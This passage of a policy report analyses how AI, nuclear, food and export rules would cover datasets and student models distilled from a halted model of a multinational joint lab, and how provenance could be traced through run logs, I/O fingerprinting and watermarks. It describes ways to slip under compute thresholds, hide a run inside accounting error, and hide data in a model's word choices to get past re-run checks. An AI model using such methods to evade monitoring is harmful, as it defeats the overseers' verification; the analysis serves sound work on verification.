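The annex to the Commission's guidelines explicitly lets developers exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model when they distill another model from it, though some law-firm summaries say the opposite. If the parent's compute counted, the training compute for the joint lab's student model would total 2.14 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 20 times the threshold.

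This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the general rule that developers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's abilities, since the student would have learned far less from an untrained teacher. It also means that data quality doesn't affect the count, so 2 trillion tokens from a badly trained model add as much as 2 trillion from an excellent model of the same size.

There is still a good case for leaving out the parent model's compute. The student in *s1* learned from just 1,000 examples written by a Google model. If the student's developers had to count all the compute Google had used to train the teacher, their small model would have looked like one of the most advanced in the world. Counting the compute of a model's whole ancestry would also be difficult, because so much of the text on the web now comes from AI models that nearly every new model would inherit some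 frontier model's compute.

The exclusion applies only to students that learn from a teacher's behaviour. If the joint lab made a smaller model by removing some of the teacher's weights and training the rest further, it would have to count the compute used to train the weights it reused, which is at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore have compute totals that differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on how the lab made them.

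But elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission says that techniques such as distillation and quantisation make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it uses "model" in a broad sense. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run, and any later development by the provider counts as part of the same model. Under this rule, a quantised copy is clearly the same model as the original. The student might be too, because the lab distilled it from the teacher after the teacher's pretraining.

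If the student and the teacher count as one model, the law already treats the student as posing a systemic risk, whether or not the lab published the synthetic data, because the teacher passed 10^25 FLOP long ago. If they count as separate models, the lab can count only the compute used to train the student and to generate the synthetic data it kept private.

The annex doesn't settle this. It excludes the parent's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which suggests the Commission thought a parent and its student could sometimes be the same model. Yet a model's own pretraining must count towards its total. Perhaps the Commission was thinking of a model that learns from an earlier version of itself. The exclusion would then stop the developer from counting the same training twice.

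The better reading is that the joint lab's student is a separate model from its teacher, because it has its own pretraining run on 10 trillion tokens and the Commission defines the start of a lifecycle by such a run. This reading would be weaker if the lab had only briefly fine-tuned a smaller model of its own, because the fine-tuning would belong to that smaller model's lifecycle. The Commission might also consider why the lab chose to distil the teacher, since it promises to assess each case individually.

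The lifecycle rule covers only work by the provider or on its behalf, so the joint lab's members might disagree about whether one member's national lab is acting for itself or for all of them. If the national lab independently fine-tuned a model that the joint lab had released, it would become the provider of the modified model only if the changes were large. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the changes used a third of the compute that went into the original.

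### Placing a model on the market

The EU's equivalent of deployment is "placing on the market", which means supplying a model for the first time for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. According to the Commission, a developer can do this by offering the model for download, through an API (a connection that lets other people's software send the model questions) or in a chatbot, or by copying it onto a customer's computers.

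A company can also place a model on the market without letting anyone outside use it. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. So if the joint lab's staff used the halted teacher to answer chemistry questions for paying companies in the EU, the teacher itself would probably be on the market. The same might be true if the lab sold a dataset that the teacher had written, because the lab couldn't make the dataset without the model.

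A free, one-off release is less clear. A lab that published hundreds of proofs, as OpenAI did, would be using its model to make something for third parties, but might not be engaged in a commercial activity. A joint lab that gave a student model to a ministry for free could make the same argument, although the Act does treat some free supply as commercial.

The EU's definition thus covers many of the outputs that a narrow reading of "when to deploy a model" would allow. But it has a different purpose. A provider becomes responsible for a model by placing it on the market, and needs no prior approval to do so. A model is also placed on the market only once, since the law refers to the first supply. If the joint lab later loosened a service's filters, it would have to reassess the risks, but it wouldn't be placing the model on the market again.

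A joint lab would also need to know who counts as the provider. When several organisations jointly have a model developed, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the whole consortium may be. If one state ran the project day to day and the others mainly voted, as in Forethought's plan, that state's organisation, as coordinator, might bear the legal duties for a model its partners had voted to deploy.

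Finally, the Act's duties depend on a connection to the EU. The student model in the first section, which went to a US government agency, would not be on the EU market if the agency used it only in the United States, even though Germany and the Netherlands are among Forethought's proposed founders. A provider outside the EU can also state clearly that nobody may distribute or use its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU, that company becomes the provider.

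### New York's short-lived clause on distillation

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The second was a model distilled from a frontier model of the first kind at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

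The joint lab's teacher is a frontier model of the first kind because it used 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $225 million at the prices in the example. The student cost $6.7 million, which is over the $5 million threshold. The definition covers distillation from a teacher's outputs as well as from the teacher itself, so selling the data to someone else before training would not exempt the student. This is the only US rule in the table that covers the student.

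However, the Act covers the student only narrowly. It counted only the final training run, so the lab could leave out the roughly $9 million spent generating the teacher's text. It also used market prices for chips, which change. The student's run would have cost less than $5 million if the chips had run at more than about 67% of their top speed, or if they had cost less than about $1.50 an hour.

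The Act's definition of distillation had three other gaps:

- The student had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher. A student that was excellent at chemistry but poor at everything else might not qualify, though it could be the most dangerous kind.
- The method had to be a form of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of the right output. If the teacher only graded the student's attempts for reinforcement learning, the lab could argue that this wasn't distillation.
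- The teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind. A developer who distilled a second student from the first one would fall outside the definition, unless it also used the original teacher.

Critics worried more that the clause was too broad. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a critique by the law firm Burgher Gray, uses as its main example a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write full safety protocols. But under the text that the legislature passed, these duties would not have covered that start-up, because they applied only to large developers, which had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models.

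The Act defined deployment unusually broadly, as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to others. It exempted training or developing that model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. Generating synthetic data for a different model isn't clearly exempt. The joint lab's teacher model might therefore have counted as deployed as soon as it started generating the student's training data, even if the data never left the lab.

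This would have mattered, because the Act forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon. If tests had already shown that the teacher could help people make such weapons, the lab would have needed a strong argument for using it at all. But under the Act, only an individual or a nongovernmental organisation could be a developer. A joint lab owned by governments could probably have avoided the Act, though a private company doing the development for it might not have.

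### California's rule, and New York's after the amendment

New York then removed the distillation clause. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended Act on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The amendment also removed the cost threshold and the ban on deployments that create an unreasonable risk. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

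In both states, a frontier model is now one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that developers must add the compute for fine-tuning and other modifications to that of the original training. A lab that fine-tuned the halted teacher would therefore still have a frontier model. But if the lab trains a new student from the beginning, the count starts from zero, and the joint lab's student used only about one-seventeenth of the threshold. Even if the lab had to count the compute the teacher used to write the training data, the total would be one-seventh of the threshold.

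Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they deploy one, and those with annual revenues above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that only uses other developers' models, including through an API, is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So neither the lab that distils the student model nor the agency that receives it would have to report anything about the student.

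California's law defines deployment more narrowly than New York's original Act did. A developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A lab's own use of its model is therefore not deployment. The law instead requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks that internal use creates. New York's amended Act also requires these summaries, normally every three months.

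A joint lab would have trouble applying the term "third party". Its member governments own it together, so a member could argue that giving a model to one of its own agencies is an internal matter. The other members would see a single government gaining a halted model's abilities. If the founders borrowed California's wording, they would have to say whether a member counts as a third party.

Companies' safety policies also vary. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers some important AI agents used only by OpenAI staff, and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only internal research on making models more capable. Both policies therefore cover some uses of a model before outsiders have access to it, but neither clearly prevents a company from using a withheld model to write training data for a model it later releases.

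### Federal rules on exports and unauthorised distillation

The US government came closest to controlling the export of models with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models (those the public cannot download) if training had used more than 10^26 operations. The count included pretraining and later stages such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the training data.

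It is debatable whether having a teacher write data counts as "collection", but the joint lab's student is far below the threshold either way. The rule would have required a licence to send the teacher's weights abroad, but not the student's. The lab would not have needed one for the 2 trillion tokens either, because the rule controlled weights, not model outputs. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

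A White House memorandum from April 2026 and H.R. 8283, a bill in the House of Representatives, address unauthorised distillation, such as the campaigns that Anthropic reported. Neither restricts what a lab chooses to export.

These measures don't address the joint lab's main problem. If a majority of its members voted to send a student model or a dataset to one government, the lab would have authorised the distillation, however strongly the minority objected. The measures would be more relevant if a member used an answering service to collect training data that the others had never agreed to provide.

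### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaties from people at MIRI have much lower thresholds because they are meant to stop the development of superintelligence, not just make companies report on their models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that exist when the agreement takes effect. Other runs above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. A shorter version for a 2026 conference keeps the 10^24 and 10^22 thresholds.

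An older draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, made approval easier to get. A government had to report a run of this size before it began, and could go ahead if nobody objected within 30 days. The newer draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can block a run by doing nothing. A joint lab would also have to decide whether silence counts as approval when it wrote its rules for transfers.

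Training the joint lab's student takes six times the 10^24 FLOP limit, so the agreement would ban it. But the draft counts only compute that adjusts a model's weights, which leaves out the 8 × 10^24 FLOP the teacher used to write the training data. A lab could therefore get a better student by using more compute on the data and less on the training. If it trained the same student only on the best 1.6 trillion tokens the teacher wrote, the run would take 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP and would be legal with the inspectors' approval.

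Inspectors would have some chance of noticing where the data came from, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would require the lab to give officials supervised access to all the training data and code for any run above 10^22 FLOP. The lab could use only training methods on an approved list, and the draft also restricts research into better methods of generating data. If officials saw worrying behaviour, they could pause a whole class of training runs, possibly including those for every student of a particular teacher model. The pause would apply to training runs, so it wouldn't stop the teacher from generating more data.

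MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says it would be preferable to limit what models can do, but nobody can know that until after training. It acknowledges that better data can produce a more capable model with less compute, but argues that the agreement's limits on research would partly prevent this. The threshold is also low because training is expected to become more efficient before any agreement takes effect. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year.

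That argument is more convincing for new and better methods than for a strong teacher that already exists. People could keep using models from before the agreement, including those that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. If the joint lab's teacher were one of them, it could keep generating data indefinitely with methods that everyone already knew. Forethought's proposal has the opposite weakness. It would require approval only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, so a member could train even the teacher without approval.

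### A small file that stays below every threshold

The earlier file of a million chemistry solutions, or 10 billion tokens, is harder to handle under all these rules. A national lab could fine-tune an existing model with 10 billion weights on the whole file, which would take 6 × 10^10 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP and cost about $670 on rented chips.

In the EU, the national lab would become the provider of the modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the lab couldn't find out or estimate the original's compute, the lowest threshold the Commission would substitute is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The fine-tuning run is 55 times smaller than that. It also costs thousands of times too little to meet New York's original clause and is far below California's threshold.

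Even under MIRI's draft, the national lab could do this without reporting it. The run would take about one-seventeenth of the 10^22 FLOP threshold, and 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could finish it in less than a day. The lab could even use a model with 100 billion weights, since that run would take only 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

The draft could set a lower threshold, but it uses 10^22 partly so that hobbyists don't cross it by accident. A threshold low enough to catch the smaller chemistry run would require monitoring everyone who spent a few hundred dollars on training, most of whom would be doing nothing of concern.

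Counting the teacher's compute would be more precise. The joint lab's teacher used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to write the million solutions, nearly 70 times as much as the small model used to learn from them. If MIRI's draft counted the compute used to generate private synthetic data, as the EU does for its 10^25 threshold, the small model's training run would be at about four times the reporting threshold. The national lab would then need approval before training, while a hobbyist using ordinary data would be unaffected.

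This combination would still miss very small files, such as the 1,000 questions in *s1*. It would also require the national lab to know the teacher's size and how many tokens the teacher generated, including discarded ones. The joint lab would have to send these figures with the file, and the national lab would have to report them honestly.

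## How nuclear, food and export law follow products made with a controlled thing

The compute thresholds in AI law measure the computing used to train a model. Governments have dealt for much longer with the products of controlled machines and organisms, such as plutonium from a reactor, oil from genetically modified soybeans, and chips made in Taiwan with American equipment. Nuclear, food and export law have different rules on when controls extend to such products.

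### Nuclear trade: "produced through the use of"

The United States can sell reactors and reactor fuel to another country only under an agreement that meets section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Cooperation with Other Nations*, sets nine requirements, most of which also cover special nuclear material "produced through the use of" what the US supplied. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if concentrated enough, a bomb.

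Suppose a country buys an American reactor and runs it on fuel from somewhere else. The reactor turns some of the uranium into plutonium. None of that plutonium came from the US, but because an American reactor produced it, the country may not use it in a weapon. It also needs US consent to send the plutonium abroad or separate it from the spent fuel. If the US shares sensitive know-how, such as how to enrich uranium, and the country uses it to build its own plant, the same conditions apply to the plant and the material it makes.

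The conditions on nuclear material don't extend to the electricity a reactor produces, which accounts for most of the reactor's value. The UK Government's *Agreement for Cooperation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2018), signed with the US, bans military use of the material but explicitly lets military bases draw power from the public grid.

The conditions in the same agreement also follow material through later transfers. Neither country may send the material on unless both agree in writing. To avoid negotiating each shipment, they exchange lists of approved destinations. Britain may send American material only to listed countries that have their own nuclear agreement with the US, and that agreement can then cover the material once it arrives. The US–UK agreement runs for 30 years, but its main conditions continue to apply after that for as long as the material stays in either country,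 unless both agree that the material is no longer usable or recoverable.

If the US supplied only some of a reactor's fuel and none of its equipment, its rights over storage, re-export and reprocessing cover a proportional share of the plutonium, so 40% American fuel gives it rights over 40%. The agreement applies the same method to "subsequent generations". If a second reactor burns that plutonium with an equal amount of other material, the US has rights over 20% of what the second reactor makes. If a reactor is American, the rights cover all the plutonium it makes.

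Material can also collect conditions from several countries. *Nuclear Material* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of uranium mined in Australia, processed in Canada, enriched in Europe and made into fuel in Japan. By the time it reaches an American power station, it may carry obligations to all four. The US tracks these obligations in a national database that receives reports from about 420 organisations and processes about a million transactions a year.

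These rules also bind the United States. American nuclear warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen that needs regular replacement because it decays by about 5.5% a year. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, makes it in reactors that also generate electricity. In 2016 the country's only enrichment plant was in New Mexico. It uses European technology under a treaty that limits its uranium to peaceful purposes. It is debatable whether that uranium may fuel a reactor that makes both electricity and tritium for warheads. The Congressional Research Service (2014), which advises Congress, found the treaty's restriction "not explicit" and open to different interpretations.

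The Department of Energy has avoided the argument by using only "unobligated" uranium for tritium. According to GAO (2014), neither this uranium nor the technology that enriched it is covered by a peaceful-use promise to another country. The US has had no plant that can make such uranium since 2013. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that existing stocks should last until the 2040s, and that the government expects to spend about $140 billion through 2105 on three projects to secure a long-term supply. A rule that follows products through every later stage can therefore be very expensive to avoid.

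If a joint lab applied the words "produced through the use of" literally to a halted model, the rule would cover a proof, a dataset, a student model trained on the dataset, and any student of that student. If the lab followed nuclear law more closely, it would list the kinds of product that matter. A proof would then be like a reactor's electricity, which is valuable but cannot produce more of itself, while the dataset and the student would be like its plutonium. The list would still need an entry for finished work that is dangerous in itself, such as a method for breaking widely used encryption.

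The conditions also depend on where inspectors can look. In August 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could let the kingdom enrich uranium, possibly with American technology. The Arms Control Association (2026), which campaigns for strong controls, objects that the agreement's extra inspections would apply only at sites where the two countries cooperate. Those inspections could miss a plant built elsewhere with the same knowledge. A joint lab would have a similar problem if it could inspect only the data centre it had sent a file to.

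### Food: "from" a modified organism but not "with" one

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003 on genetically modified food and feed* (2003) requires authorisation before anyone can market food or animal feed that contains, consists of or is "produced from" a genetically modified organism. Under the preamble, the regulation covers food produced "from" such an organism but not food produced "with" one. The test is whether the food contains material derived from the organism.

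Suppose a company presses oil from modified soybeans. The oil is made from the beans, so it needs authorisation and a label, even if no laboratory could find any modified DNA or protein in it. The regulation also covers the leftover meal, which the company sells as cattle feed. Milk and meat from cows that eat the meal need neither authorisation nor a label, because the regulation treats products from animals that ate modified feed as made "with" the modified organism. It also leaves out food made with a modified processing aid, a substance that manufacturers use only during production.

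Whether this rule would cover a halted model's products depends on what counts as the model's "material". If only its weights count, the rule would cover a quantised copy but not a proof, a dataset or a distilled student, because those three don't contain the halted model's weights. If its outputs count too, the rule would also cover the proof and the dataset, which are like the oil and the meal. It would still not cover the student, which is like the cow because it was trained on the dataset and leaves the lab as a new set of weights.

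A joint lab that trained the student itself could then send it anywhere without breaking the rule, although the student may carry more of the teacher's ability than the proof does. The exemption makes sense for cattle because a cow doesn't acquire a soybean's modification by eating it, whereas a student acquires some of its teacher's abilities from the data, which is why it is trained that way.

The regulation's treatment of accidents would be more useful. Food needs no label for traces that make up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient, provided they are accidental or technically unavoidable and the company can show that it took steps to prevent them. A similar exemption would protect a national lab that had unknowingly collected some of a halted model's text from the web, but not one that deliberately mixed in 0.9%.

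Two other provisions of the regulation cover points that the rules for AI leave open. "Placing on the market" includes any transfer, "whether free of charge or not", so the argument that a gift to a ministry is not commercial would fail. The regulation also has a procedure for deciding whether a type of food falls within its scope. Forethought's draft treaty has no similar procedure for deciding what counts as deployment.

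One EU rule on genetically modified food would be risky to copy. Once the EU has authorised a modified organism for food use, foods made from it generally need no separate authorisation, though they must meet the conditions of the original one. If a vote to approve a teacher model also approved the students distilled from it, the lab could release a student that had lost the teacher's safety behaviour.

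### Export control: direct products and small shares

The US Export Administration Regulations can apply to goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can fall under US control if it was made directly with certain US technology or software, or if it came from a factory or major piece of factory equipment that is itself a product of such technology. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for the Chinese company Huawei. A Taiwanese factory that used American chipmaking equipment then needed a US licence to ship such a chip, even if the chip contained no American parts.

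Under the de minimis rule, foreign goods that contain controlled American parts or software generally stay outside US control if the American content is no more than 25% of their value, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. A European company could therefore sell a $1 million machine with $200,000 of controlled American parts to a customer in Brazil without a US licence, but not to one in Iran. For some sensitive items, any American content is enough to bring the goods under US control. The exemption wouldn't have helped the factory that made Huawei's chips, because the direct product rule applies even to goods with no American content.

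In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department soon decided to rescind, extended the idea of a direct product to AI. It covered the weights of the most powerful closed models even if they were trained outside the US, as long as the training used advanced chips already under US control. The rule treated the weights as a product of the chips, in the same way that goods can be a direct product of factory equipment.

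That version would have been little use to a joint lab, because it traced a model to the chips used to train it and not to its teacher model. Two student models trained on the same number of identical chips would have had the same status, even if one had learned from a halted model and the other from public text. The rule covered only weights, so it would not have applied to a proof or a dataset.

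The general direct product rule is a closer match if the halted model stands in for the US technology. The regulations define a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or software, and a proof or a dataset fits that definition. A student model trained later on a stored dataset is a product of a product, so its status is doubtful. If the halted model scores the student's answers during training, as in on-policy distillation, the student looks more like an immediate product. The rule could therefore cover one student but not another that is equally capable, because of how the lab trained them.

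Publication would also change the result, because the regulations generally exclude published information. They would not cover OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, or a halted model's dataset once the lab had posted it online. The EU's exclusion of public synthetic data has the same weakness.

The table shows how far each rule would reach if a joint lab adopted its wording for a halted model.

| Wording | Reaches a proof? | Reaches a dataset? | Reaches a distilled student? |
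|---|---|---|---|
| "Produced through the use of" (nuclear), read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the student's own students |
| "Produced from" (food), if outputs count as material | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct product (export) | Yes, unless published | Yes, unless published | Depends on the training method |
| More than 25% controlled content (export) | Yes, unless published | Yes, unless published or at least 75% from other sources | Depends on how the lab measures the share |

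### Why data is harder to follow than uranium

Nuclear accounting works because uranium can be in only one place at a time. An inspector adds what a plant received to what it had at the start, and compares the total with what it shipped plus what is left. If someone has taken ten kilograms, the figures don't match. Copying a dataset leaves the original in place, so this method would not detect the copy.

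Section 123 agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons give the US the right to demand its material back if the country tests a nuclear device, and a country that returns its plutonium no longer has it. Demanding a dataset back achieves little, because a member state may keep a copy, along with any student model it has already trained.

Nuclear law protects information, which is easy to copy, by requiring promises from recipients or by barring its transfer, and doesn't try to count copies. Under the US–UK agreement, recipients promise to use information only for the agreed purposes and not to pass it to third parties without written consent. The agreement also bars the US from transferring Restricted Data, the US legal category for secrets such as weapon designs. Members of a joint lab would have the same two choices for a dataset.

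Uranium is also interchangeable, so companies can swap obligations without harm and without moving any material. If one plant has uranium with a Canadian obligation and another has the same amount and type without one, they can exchange the obligations on paper. GAO counted 817 such exchanges in the United States between October 2003 and November 2015, nearly all by commercial companies.

Tokens are not interchangeable in this way. If a national lab could swap labels, it could move the conditions on a billion tokens of a halted model's chemistry traces to a billion tokens of ordinary web text, and then use the traces freely. Even data from a single teacher model varies widely in value, as the choice of questions in *s1* showed.

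Measuring the teacher's share of a student is harder still. The student in the earlier compute example trained on 10 trillion tokens, of which a halted teacher had written 2 trillion. The teacher's share of that student could be any of these figures:

| What the lab measures | Teacher's share of the student |
|---|---|
| Weights copied from the teacher | 0% |
| Tokens in the training data | 20% |
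| Compute for writing the teacher's data and training the student | 57% |
| The same, plus the compute that trained the teacher | 97% |

Under a 25% threshold, the student would be exempt on the first two measures and controlled on the other two. None of the four measures shows how much of the student's ability came from the teacher. The 1,000 questions in *s1* were a tiny fraction of the text the student had already learned from, and the student that learned to count letters was trained on data with no letter counting in it.

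The lab could better estimate the teacher's contribution by training the same student again without the teacher's data and comparing the two models. But this would give a difference in test scores, which would vary with the test, rather than a fraction of the model. A nuclear plant can meet a 20% obligation by setting aside 20 kilograms in every 100, but a lab cannot set aside a fifth of a student's weights and release the rest, because what the student learned from the teacher is spread through all the weights.

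## Tracing a dataset or a model back to its source

Members of a joint lab can enforce a rule on datasets and student models made from a halted model only if they can show where a given file or model came from. They can check the lab's records or test the file or model itself for traces of the halted model. Records are more precise, but they depend on the record keeper's honesty.

### Run logs

The simplest record is a log of every run of the halted model, with the prompts, the outputs, the time and the person who ordered the run. If members suspect that a national lab holds a file that the halted model wrote, staff can search the log for a few sentences from the file. A long match almost certainly shows where the text came from. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that the text came from elsewhere, since somebody could have run the model without logging it.

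Compute accounting is a way to look for unlogged runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a data centre's operator declares what its chips did, re-runs part of the work to support the declarations, and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If the declared work accounts for all the capacity, none was left for a secret training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds a framework on this principle.

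The accounts are never exact. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that the operator declares as 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips at half their top speed could write the million chemistry solutions, which take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, in 13 minutes. That is less than 1% of a day, so it could go unnoticed even in accounts accurate to within 1%.

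### Logs of data leaving the building

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would monitor every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each batch of data, it would compute a hash, a short code that changes completely if even one character of the data changes. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the data centre's operator would have to keep the data. If the inspectors later asked about a hash, the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. Optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other controlled. In a joint lab, the state that runs the data centre would be the operator and the other members would be the inspectors.

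The inspectors could check a random sample of the records. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 would include at least one misreported record 96% of the time, however much traffic there was. If the operator claimed that an approved model wrote a file, the facility could also re-run that model with the same prompts and random seed, which should produce the same text. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already reproduce their outputs exactly when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same.

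Nobody has built the device yet, and it would leave gaps. A model often has several good choices for the next word, so an operator could hide data in the choices it makes in ordinary replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get past checks that re-run the computation. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips all serving customers, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out the chemistry solutions, about 20 gigabytes, in little more than an hour. A network log also wouldn't record a disk carried out of the building. A hash identifies only an exact copy, so it can't link a reworded solution to the original.

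### Lineage records

A lineage record lists the models and data that went into making a model. When the joint lab trains a student model itself, staff can compile the record during training and include the hash of every file. The record should include any teacher model that only graded the student's outputs. A national lab would write its own records, however, and could leave out a file it had no right to use.

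A record of the order in which a model saw its training data is much harder to dispute. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that models tend to remember best the data they saw last. If a developer shuffles the training data at random and records the order, it can check whether a suspect model remembers the later texts better. In a test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the probability of such a match by chance was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. Members could use this method to show that someone had fine-tuned a copy of the halted model. It probably wouldn't identify a distilled student, which sees different data in a different order.

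### How a watermark test works

If the records are incomplete or a member disputes them, the lab may find evidence in the text. It can prepare by adding a statistical watermark, a pattern in the model's word choices that readers don't notice but anyone with the secret key can detect.

In the simplest scheme, the key and the last few tokens determine a "green list", which is a random half of the vocabulary. The list changes with every new token, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. To test a text, someone with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. About half the tokens in an unmarked text should be green, and the z-score measures how far the count is above that:

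z = (green tokens − expected green tokens) / √(tokens × green share × (1 − green share))

Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones, where 100 are expected. The denominator is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

A fainter watermark takes much more text to detect. In this example, 65% of the tokens are green. If only 51.5% were green, the test would need 20,000 tokens to reach the same z-score. Student models usually pick up a faint version of their teacher's watermark, so researchers test them on far more text than a single document contains.

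### Whether students inherit the watermark

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a watermark in a teacher model's text can pass to a student model trained on it. They called such text "radioactive" because it contaminates the student. They had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and trained a Llama 1 model on mixtures in which between 0% and 100% of the text was watermarked.

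With access to the student's weights, the researchers could feed it marked text and check whether its predictions favoured green tokens. After scoring 225,000 tokens, they detected the mark even when only 5% of the training text carried it, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a model not trained on marked text would score as high. With access only to the student's answers, they had to score 600,000 tokens, and at least 10% of the training text had to carry the mark.

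Sander and colleagues did much better when they had the marked text that the student had trained on. They could then detect the training even without the weights, when only 1% of the training data was marked. A company that sells access to its model may not know which answers a copier used, but a joint lab could keep a copy of every file it sent out. The lab would have to leave out word sequences that the student could have copied from a marked prompt. When the researchers scored those too, the test wrongly flagged models that had never trained on marked text.

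Researchers later found the same effect with reasoning traces. *TextSeal* (2026) describes students that gained 11 to 15 points on a test of school mathematics after training on 2,000 to 2,400 traces. The researchers tried three watermarks and detected each one in the students' predictions. For detection, they used the students' weights, the training traces and 1.4 to 2.2 million scored tokens.

One of the three was SynthID, and Claude's watermark is a version of it, according to *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises machine-readable marks in the output of every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August 2026. That commitment came too late to help settle the July dispute over Kimi K3.

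### Tests that use only the student's answers

If a member state refuses to hand over its model's weights, the other states can examine only the model's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger mark for this situation. The method uses a small model in place of the unknown student to predict which green tokens a student would learn most readily, and makes the teacher favour those tokens. In the experiments, students trained on the teacher's answers to 7,473 school mathematics problems.

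Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, improved the test instead. They trained 1,200 students of 24 designs, each on 1,900 marked traces, and asked each one 1,900 new mathematics questions. From about a million tokens of answers, they calculated how the weights of a small fixed model would have to change to make those answers more likely. They did the same for text that the teacher wrote with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys, and removed the changes common to all models that do mathematics. If the real key's changes match the student's more closely than any decoy's do, the student probably learned from the marked text, since a model that hadn't trained on it would give that result only once in 1,000 tests.

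Li and colleagues put a traceable mark on a teacher model that only grades the student's work. They gave the grader a hidden preference, such as for one of two valid ways to solve a programming problem, and it raised or lowered the scores of good answers by 5% of the scale to favor that preference. After many rounds of reinforcement learning, students came to prefer the same methods. This could help a joint lab enforce a rule that covers grades as well as text.

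| Test | Students with the mark | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, ordinary green list | 100 | 24% | None in 100 |
| Xu and colleagues, improved mark | 100 | 55% | None in 100 |
| Chang and colleagues, mark that depends on one previous token | 1,200 | 79% | 0.1% |
| Chang and colleagues, mark that depends on three previous tokens | 1,200 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues, grades only | 8 | All 8 | None in 40 |

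These rates come from different student models and different marks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Zero false alarms in 100 tests is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, and zero in 40 with about 7%. Xu and colleagues' stronger marks also made the teacher model's output worse, with more mistakes and repetition.

Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence because they tested so many student models. Most of the students their method missed had failed to learn the mathematics, and a joint lab would worry about those least. But with the three-token mark, the method caught only 24% of the students built on one capable Qwen model. Their largest student had 8.2 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the test would work on a leading national lab's model.

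### Tests for a shared origin

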